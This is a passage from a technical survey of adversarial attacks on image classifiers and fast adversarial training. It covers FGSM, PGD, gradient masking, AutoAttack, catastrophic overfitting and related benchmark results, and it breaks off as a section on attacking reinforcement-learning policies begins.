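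A random start helps when the gradient at the original input is misleading. Suppose the loss has a slope of +1 everywhere except within 0.01 of the original input, where its slope is −1. Among perturbations δ between −0.3 and 0.3, the loss is highest at δ = 0.3, where it has risen by 0.28. FGSM follows the slope at the original input and moves to δ = −0.3, where the loss has fallen by 0.28. Repeated steps of 0.02 from the original input also fail, because they alternate between −0.02 and 0. But from any starting point above 0.01, the same steps reach 0.3. About 48% of random starts are above 0.01, so one run fails about half the time, while five runs all fail only about 4% of the time.

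In real networks, restarts often matter less than this. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart in the ball but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist.

PGD takes roughly one gradient computation for each step of each restart. The results below are for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples, with ε = 0.3.

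| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

On this robust network, using 2,000 times the computation lowers accuracy by another 6.3 percentage points. That much computation is practical for a single test, but training on PGD examples requires running the attack on every batch. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) describes PGD training on ImageNet with 53 workers, each with its own graphics processor.

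### Networks that resist only the one-step attack

Mądry and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 networks trained on clean images, on FGSM examples and on PGD examples. They attacked all of them at 8/255. For the wider of their two architectures, the accuracies were:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
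| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples looks by far the most robust of the three when tested only with FGSM, but it is the least robust under PGD, worse even than the undefended network. The narrower architecture gave the same result, with 90.9% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar failure on ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. Under that attack, with perturbations of up to 16/255, its accuracy was 73.9%, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. Under the iterative version, the accuracies were 1.5% and 0.7%, so almost the entire gain disappeared.

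At small perturbation budgets, FGSM often finds nearly the same examples as PGD, so Mądry and colleagues consider it a reasonable attack to train on. At larger budgets, a model trained on FGSM can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD partway through training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Gradient masking

Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the one point in each norm ball that FGSM selects. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, with a low loss throughout the ball, or it can develop gradient masking, where the loss curves so sharply near the image that the gradient leads FGSM to a harmless point while adversarial examples remain elsewhere in the ball.

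They found evidence of masking in the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they hadn't vanished, but their direction had become a poor indicator of where the loss was high.

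Perturbations computed on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. One-step perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, while those from the trained one gave it 31.1%. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker perturbations, as well as making the network more resistant to a particular kind of perturbation.

Tramèr and colleagues used the random first step of R+FGSM to expose masking. This step escapes the misleading curvature if the curvature is confined to a small region around the image. The table shows ImageNet error rates for attacks towards the least likely class, with a total budget of 16/256.

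| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then one gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary training | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on one-step examples | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on one-step examples | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 misclassifies 22.0% of clean images, so it looks almost immune at an error rate of 26.6%. The random step raises the error rate to 64.8%, higher than with two gradient steps, so for this network a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the gradient.

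The random step can reveal masking but can't rule it out. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples had 95.0% accuracy when the attack began with a random step, but 0.0% under PGD. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples, and it correctly classified more than 90% of such examples but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

Transferred examples can reveal gradient masking that the random step misses. FGSM examples from an independently trained ordinary network reduced the accuracy of that same CIFAR-10 network to 53.7%, whereas examples computed from its own gradients left it at 95.1%. An attacker who has the weights can also use transferred examples, so a white-box attack that does worse than transfer is using the weights poorly.

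### Label leaking

Masking explains why FGSM fails against such a network, but not why the network classifies attacked images more accurately (95.1%) than clean ones (90.3%). Kurakin and colleagues found the same effect on ImageNet, where an Inception v3 trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255.

Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. In the simplest case, the logistic model that distinguishes 3s from 7s, the attack's two fixed patterns would be enough to identify the digit. In a deep network the perturbation varies from image to image, but the researchers believe it remains simple and predictable enough for the network to learn.

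They say a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. They went back to the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found up to 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. The attack caused many more errors than that, which explains why no one had noticed the leaking.

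Label leaking doesn't occur with attacks that don't use the true label. When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones. Label leaking also disappeared under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

Testing with the version of FGSM that uses the predicted label avoids label leaking. Training on examples from that version raised accuracy under ordinary FGSM at 16/255 only to 40.0%, from 36.7% without any adversarial training. Avoiding label leaking doesn't prevent masking either. The Inception v3 trained on least-likely-class examples showed no leaking, but its accuracy fell to 1.5% under the iterative attack.

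### What a failed attack proves

FGSM proves that a model is vulnerable when it finds an image inside the norm ball that the model misclassifies, but a failed attack shows only that the model classifies one point in the ball correctly. Accuracy under FGSM can therefore be much higher than robust accuracy. For the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, it is 95 percentage points higher.

PGD can fail too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. For example, a defence might round pixel values before classifying an image. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so neither FGSM nor PGD gets a usable gradient. The researchers applied such a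 step normally in the forward pass but treated it as leaving its input unchanged in the backward pass, which is a good approximation when its output is close to its input. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. With each defence used on its own, these and related methods reduced accuracy to at most 9% for six of the seven and to 55% for the other.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

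- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points in the ball, finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

None of these would happen if the white-box attack always found the worst point in the ball. They suggest a problem with the attack, so the tester should improve it before drawing conclusions about the model. The first item has been reported in some experiments on reinforcement learning agents, where FGSM beat PGD.

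A model with gradient masking may not show every sign of it. PGD is much more effective than FGSM against the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, so comparing one-step and iterative attacks does not reveal the masking, but the transfer test does.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to confirm that the success rate doesn't rise, and trying at least ten random starts. They call for an attack that needs no gradients and for transferring adversarial examples from a similar undefended model. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks with steps of 1/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed far more. An image should count as robust only if it survives every attack, because each attack fools the model on different images and averaging their results would hide this.

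Passing these checks doesn't prove robustness either. Carlini and colleagues described their list as neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs as a conclusive test. They studied defences that add random noise inside the network and argued that the signs don't cover every case of obfuscation.

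In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD runs on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients, so a smooth attack is not evidence of robustness. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule used 20 steps, a random start and three restarts, and kept the worst result for each image.

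### AutoAttack

Many weak evaluations come from poorly chosen attack settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to choose these settings. They traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss.

Their version of PGD, called APGD, adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the ball, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best point found. This lets it explore the ball with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

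The weakness of the cross-entropy loss is that its computed gradient can be zero for a very confident model. Multiplying all the class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of the model's answers. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where a logit is a class score before the softmax:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. One CIFAR-10 defence had 79.67% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% against a targeted version with DLR.

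AutoAttack runs its four attacks with fixed settings:

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss on the correct class | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Aims at nine wrong classes in turn | 900 steps |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | 900 steps |
| Square Attack | Searches at random, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

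An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, because one attack can fail completely against a defence where another succeeds. On another CIFAR-10 defence, FAB left accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%, but Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The original test of the one model whose accuracy AutoAttack didn't lower had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, and its result differed from AutoAttack's by 0.03 points. The robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

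### Testing defences in 2025 and 2026

A credible claim of robustness now needs AutoAttack results at a stated budget, evidence that the attacks worked properly, and an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. The RobustBench leaderboard still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular response to the checklist of Carlini and colleagues, because it has fixed settings and varied attacks.

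*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), an example of current practice, tests a new defence with 1 to 200 attack steps at 8/255 and with larger perturbation budgets, and reports accuracy under each part of AutoAttack separately. Accuracy was highest under Square Attack, as expected for a black-box attack on a model with useful gradients. Given the objection from Popovic and colleagues, these checks make gradient masking less likely but don't rule it out.

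AutoAttack can't replace an adaptive attack, and Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, even though the original papers had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing.

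A recent defence gives a ten-class model ten extra outputs, called dummy classes, each paired with a real class. Training teaches the model to assign adversarial examples to the dummy partner of their correct class, and the model then converts that dummy class back into the correct answer. AutoAttack perturbs the input to raise any other output above the correct one. The dummy partner is the easiest output to raise, but raising it leaves the final answer unchanged. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attacks the correct class and its dummy partner together. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured robust accuracy fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

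Masking can also come from the attacker's choice of loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes "imbalanced gradients", where one term of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the attack in a poor direction. Differences between implementations of the same attack also cause errors. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares implementations under one protocol and ranks them on a public leaderboard.

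Adversarial training has held up better than most defences under this scrutiny. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still empirically robust, but says that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and doesn't generalise to other kinds of attack. *Position* (2025) attributes part of the slow progress on small perturbations to weak evaluations, and argues that defences for large language models are even harder to evaluate.

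FGSM remains useful for comparing models that nobody claims are robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, uses FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference to measure. The resulting scores show which models withstand these attacks better, but not that any of them would withstand a stronger one.

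## Training on one-step examples

Because FGSM needs only one gradient, a developer can attack every batch of images during training and teach the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. FGSM was designed partly for this procedure, which is called adversarial training. Networks trained on FGSM examples become more robust, but they can lose almost all of that robustness within a single pass through the training data (one epoch).

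### The mixed objective

Goodfellow and colleagues minimised a weighted average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" sets α to 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough that no other values were tried. Each training step recomputes the adversarial examples using the model's current weights.

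The first benefit of adversarial training was better accuracy on clean digits. A maxout network on MNIST, already regularised with dropout (switching off random units during training), improved from 0.94% error to 0.84%. The team then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. They chose when to stop training by the error on attacked validation digits, because the clean validation error had levelled off. The larger network averaged 0.782% error over five runs. Without adversarial training, it overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

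The network's error under FGSM at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence on misclassified examples was still 81.4%. The test included no multi-step attack, so the worst-case error may be far higher than 17.9%. FGSM examples computed on the original network gave the trained network an error of 19.6%, slightly more than examples computed from its own gradients, which is a faint sign of gradient masking.

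### What the objective penalises

In the two-class logistic model, the effect of this training has an exact formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and write m = y(w·x + b) for the margin, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). FGSM lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so training on attacked examples alone minimises

log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

(The formula printed in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y. This must be a slip, since it would reward large weights for one of the two classes.)

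The result resembles ℓ1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But adversarial training subtracts the term from the margin, inside the loss, so it adds very little to the loss once the margin is large. In the earlier four-input example, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.4. The attack adds 0.188 to the loss of an input with a margin of 0.32, but only about 0.003 if the margin is 5. Weight decay with the same coefficient would add 0.4 regardless of the margin.

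Weight decay is therefore more pessimistic than adversarial training. With many classes it overestimates the attacker's effect even more, because it treats every class score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST by training with ε = 0.25, whereas a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network stuck above 5% error on its own training data. However, if a model fits its data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse, because the margins stay small and the penalty never fades.

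For a deep network, the linear approximation gives J(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁ for the loss after an FGSM step. Substituting this into the mixed objective with α = 0.5 gives

J̃ ≈ J(θ, x, y) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)‖₁.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, to first order, training on FGSM examples is ordinary training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient. They extend the result to other norms, with a penalty that uses the dual norm of the gradient. The ℓ2 version matches double backpropagation, a regulariser that Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data.

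FGSM training also applies this penalty with less computation than penalising the gradient directly, which means differentiating a gradient. It needs only the ordinary weight gradient at a second image. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the sign function has a derivative of zero, so the weight gradient doesn't account for how the attack changes when the weights change. To first order this doesn't matter, because a sign flips only where that component of the input gradient passes through zero and contributes nothing to the norm.

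The equivalence no longer holds when the loss curves sharply inside the norm ball. Training can then lower the loss at the end of the FGSM step by increasing the curvature instead of reducing the slope, which results in gradient masking. After that, the attack produces harmless examples, and training on them does not make the network robust.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues called this kind of sudden collapse catastrophic overfitting. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion recorded one in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the one-step attack was close to the best available.

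The failure occurs even in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of a few filters, and found that even one filter can make the loss sharply nonlinear near an image. Training on two steps of PGD also collapses at larger perturbation budgets.

Whether training collapses also depends partly on chance. When *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* substituted an FGSM step into its own recipe, training collapsed with one of three random seeds.

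Multi-step training has a milder problem called robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) describes it as a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to PGD disappears on the training images as well.

### Starting from a random point

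As a remedy, Wong and colleagues proposed starting each FGSM step from a random point in the ball. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, measuring accuracy under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts.

| Starting point and step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| The image itself, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The image itself, 8/255, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
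| Random, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The robustness appears to be real. Wong and colleagues used an exact solver on small MNIST networks to find the share of digits whose classification no perturbation of up to 0.1 could change. It was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

They also reported reaching 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in about 6 minutes, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original PGD training on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from shortcuts that don't depend on FGSM, chiefly a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. PGD training with the same shortcuts took only 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack accounts for the remaining factor of nearly three.

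Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM only produces examples at the corners of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the random start's benefit doesn't come from variety inside the ball.

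Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With a random start and steps of 10/255, the average perturbation is about as long as with plain FGSM and steps of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM at 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, and the random start reached 45.60%. In these experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was still zero at 10/255.

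### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM finds the worst point in the ball if the input gradient is the same everywhere in it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how well gradients agree, by taking the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point η away from it:

cos(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), ∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)).

The cosine is 1 when the loss is linear within the ball and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. It fell abruptly when training collapsed. To prevent this, they proposed GradAlign, which adds a multiple of one minus this cosine to the training loss and so penalizes the curvature that makes FGSM fail. In their tests, GradAlign prevented collapse at perturbation budgets where the random start did not.

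GradAlign roughly triples the computation needed for FGSM training because its penalty contains gradients, which training has to differentiate again. The strength of the penalty also needs retuning for each perturbation budget and dataset, which may explain why GradAlign collapsed in all three of its runs in a later comparison at 16/255.

A cheaper method appeared in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022). N-FGSM adds uniform noise of up to 2ε to each pixel value, computes the gradient at the noisy image, and takes a full FGSM step from there:

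x′ = x + η + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x + η, y)), with each ηᵢ drawn from [−2ε, 2ε].

Unlike the method of Wong and colleagues, N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbed image back to the ball around the clean image. It treats the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack, so a training image can differ from the original by up to 3ε. Clipping would often remove much of the FGSM step and leave a perturbation closer to pure noise, and it lowered robust accuracy in the team's tests.

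These results don't fit well with the explanation based on perturbation length. N-FGSM perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM, assuming the gradient's signs are unrelated to the noise, yet training stays stable. Without noise, training still collapsed at every larger step size that de Jorge and colleagues tried. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gave zero. The noise seems to keep the loss smooth around each image, as GradAlign does by design. Plots of the loss surface look alike after N-FGSM and GradAlign training.

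Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the class scores instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise.

N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the computation. On ImageNet at ε = 6/255, it reached 17.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.5% for FGSM with a random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Its standard settings failed in a few cases, such as a wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, which needed noise of 4ε. Ten-step PGD training still produced more robust models, and its advantage grew with ε.

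### Drift that the training loss barely registers

These remedies change the attack or the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines the weights instead. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255, using three different seeds. All three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. In one of them, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch.

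Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. This table compares the last healthy network with the next one saved:

| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under 10 steps of PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

Clean accuracy rose as robust accuracy fell, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well. A finer-grained record gave some warning, as the cosine between the two attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped.

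Pan also kept a running average w̄ of the current weights w, updated after each batch with a coefficient of 0.0005. The average therefore reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, or five epochs. A network using the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout the collapse.

To see what separated the two networks, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from w̄ to w and recomputed the FGSM attack at each point. On lines that ended at collapsed weights, PGD accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. Updates are proportional to the slope of the loss, so when the slope is close to zero, they do little to reverse the drift.

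The 7.5% change in loss may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan trained with heavy label smoothing, which spreads 40% of the target probability over the classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below about 1.5, and guessing gives a loss of 2.3. A 7.5% change in a loss of 2.0 would then be nearly a fifth of the range between those values. In the collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy under the training attack doubled, which suggests that training favors the collapsed weights over the earlier ones.

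### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights w̄ stay robust, training can return to them. Pan measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and replaces the current weights w with w̄ if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best so far. In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

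The timing of the reset matters a good deal. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and accuracy was 7.94%.

The rule works with a training method that Pan designed for it, which penalises differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images. Two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them, and the runs with resets enabled averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Three of those four runs never needed a reset. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a control experiment, a reset at a fixed epoch rescued the same run almost as well, so the averaged weights matter more than how trouble is detected.

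The resets aren't enough for plain FGSM training, where the result was only 38.34%. With no limit on their number, 68 resets took place in 100 epochs. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift. Random movements partly cancel in an average, but a steady drift carries the average with it, about 2,000 batches behind the weights. The average can therefore remain intact when the weights collapse, as it did in the timeline above, and still be moving in the same direction. Each reset returns the network to slightly worse weights, and the same drift resumes.

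Pan's informal mathematics is inconclusive because Pan assumes that the unbiased drift grows over time like a random walk while its running average shrinks, but the running average of a random walk also grows. The measured lag between the weights and their average is better evidence.

### A trigger hidden in the perturbation

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker plants a small pattern in the training data so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to the correct class, and that a collapsed network has developed a separate pathway that responds to it. If they are right, the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues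 found on ImageNet was an early example of the same effect.

The behaviour of collapsed networks fits the comparison. After training with a random start at 16/255, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 80.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 76.6% of FGSM images, but no PGD images. Penalising the part of the perturbation shared by images of one class prevented the collapse. One epoch of fine-tuning on clean images, a standard treatment for backdoors, also restored a collapsed network, although the collapse tended to return.

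Other evidence fits the trigger explanation less well. A class-specific trigger should make perturbations for different classes more distinct in a collapsed network, but they overlapped completely there and were easy to tell apart in a healthy one. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a weak component of the perturbation.

They also found that collapsed networks contain unusually large weights, which they suspect form the extra pathway. Penalising these outliers kept training stable and gave 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, compared with zero for the collapsed network. Pan found a more diffuse change at 8/255. Restoring the most-changed layers to their healthy state raised PGD accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% for the healthy network. Penalising outlying weights could still work even if they are only part of the mechanism.

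### Choosing the step from the curvature

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. They tested a collapsed network, trained with a budget of 8/255, against FGSM steps of many lengths. Its accuracy was high at some lengths and dropped sharply at others, including 2/255. The network had learned to withstand only steps of particular lengths, which the team calls epsilon overfitting.

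Their method estimates how far the attack should go before the loss starts to fall. Write g for the input gradient, p for its signs and H for the matrix of second derivatives. A step of length a along p changes the loss by approximately

a‖g‖₁ + a²(p·Hp)/2.

If the loss curves downwards, this is highest at a* = −‖g‖₁/(p·Hp). Computing H would be far too slow, but a second gradient g′, taken after a trial step of length a₀, is approximately g + a₀Hp. Substituting this gives

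a* = a₀ / (1 − p·g′/‖g‖₁).

In the earlier one-coordinate example, the loss is δ − 5δ², and its derivative is 1 at the original input and 0.8 after a step of 0.02. The formula gives 0.02/(1 − 0.8) = 0.1, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

The second gradient takes little extra computation because training already backpropagates on the attacked image to update the weights, and only has to continue to the input. This gradient is computed too late to set the current batch's step, so SORA uses a running average from earlier batches to set the next one. For each pixel value, it then draws a separate step size between zero and a*, which is capped at 2ε. A fall in the cosine between the two gradients can also warn that accuracy under FGSM and PGD is about to diverge. In one FGSM run, the cosine began to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before the divergence was visible.

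On CIFAR-10, the estimated step was nearly always at its cap, so the curvature made little difference. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, where SORA's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.5%, compared with 1.9% for N-FGSM. Removing the adaptive step lowered SORA's accuracy under PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Teymourian and colleagues ran each rival method with one fixed configuration, but they also searched for better settings and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

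### Robustness per second of training

Papers on one-step training have used different networks, schedules and amounts of data, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained about twenty methods under one protocol. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18, 100 epochs, a budget of 8/255 and three random seeds. The table gives a selection. Of the one-step methods, NuAT and LIET did best under AutoAttack.

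| Training method | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

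For every method, Pan and Yao kept the weights from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so plain FGSM could reach 37.3% even if its training collapsed later. When Pan repeated this protocol, the collapse came at epochs 19 to 21, so about four fifths of the 1,996 seconds were spent training a network that had already collapsed. Without a multi-step attack to choose the epoch, the final network would have had almost no robustness.

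This selection can also miss a failure. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. At least one run must have been close to zero, yet the average under 50 steps of PGD was still 47.2%.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods, but they list PGD training both with and without it. Most likely, the one-step methods used averaging and the 44.3% PGD result didn't. Pan's later paper supports this, since it says the averaged weights rescued the benchmark's plain FGSM result.

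If so, the claim that good one-step methods beat PGD training depends on an uneven comparison. Against PGD with averaging, the best of them are 0.4 to 0.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10 but still take only about 40% of the time. The absolute times are less informative because the benchmark doesn't specify its graphics processor. FGSM training took about 20 seconds per epoch there, but *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports 10 seconds on an Nvidia A100.

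The ranking also depends on the attack and the dataset. LIET, which Pan and Yao helped develop, beats averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under 50 steps of PGD but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, LIET scores 19.9% under AutoAttack and averaged PGD training scores 19.8%, while NuAT, the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, scores only 10.2%.

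## Choosing the loss when the target is a policy

FGSM needs a loss to differentiate. For an image classifier, the loss can be computed from the correct label, but the screens of a video game aren't labeled with the correct move. An attacker therefore has to choose a loss for a trained agent, and an attack based on a poorly chosen loss can change the agent's action without lowering its score.

### States, actions and returns

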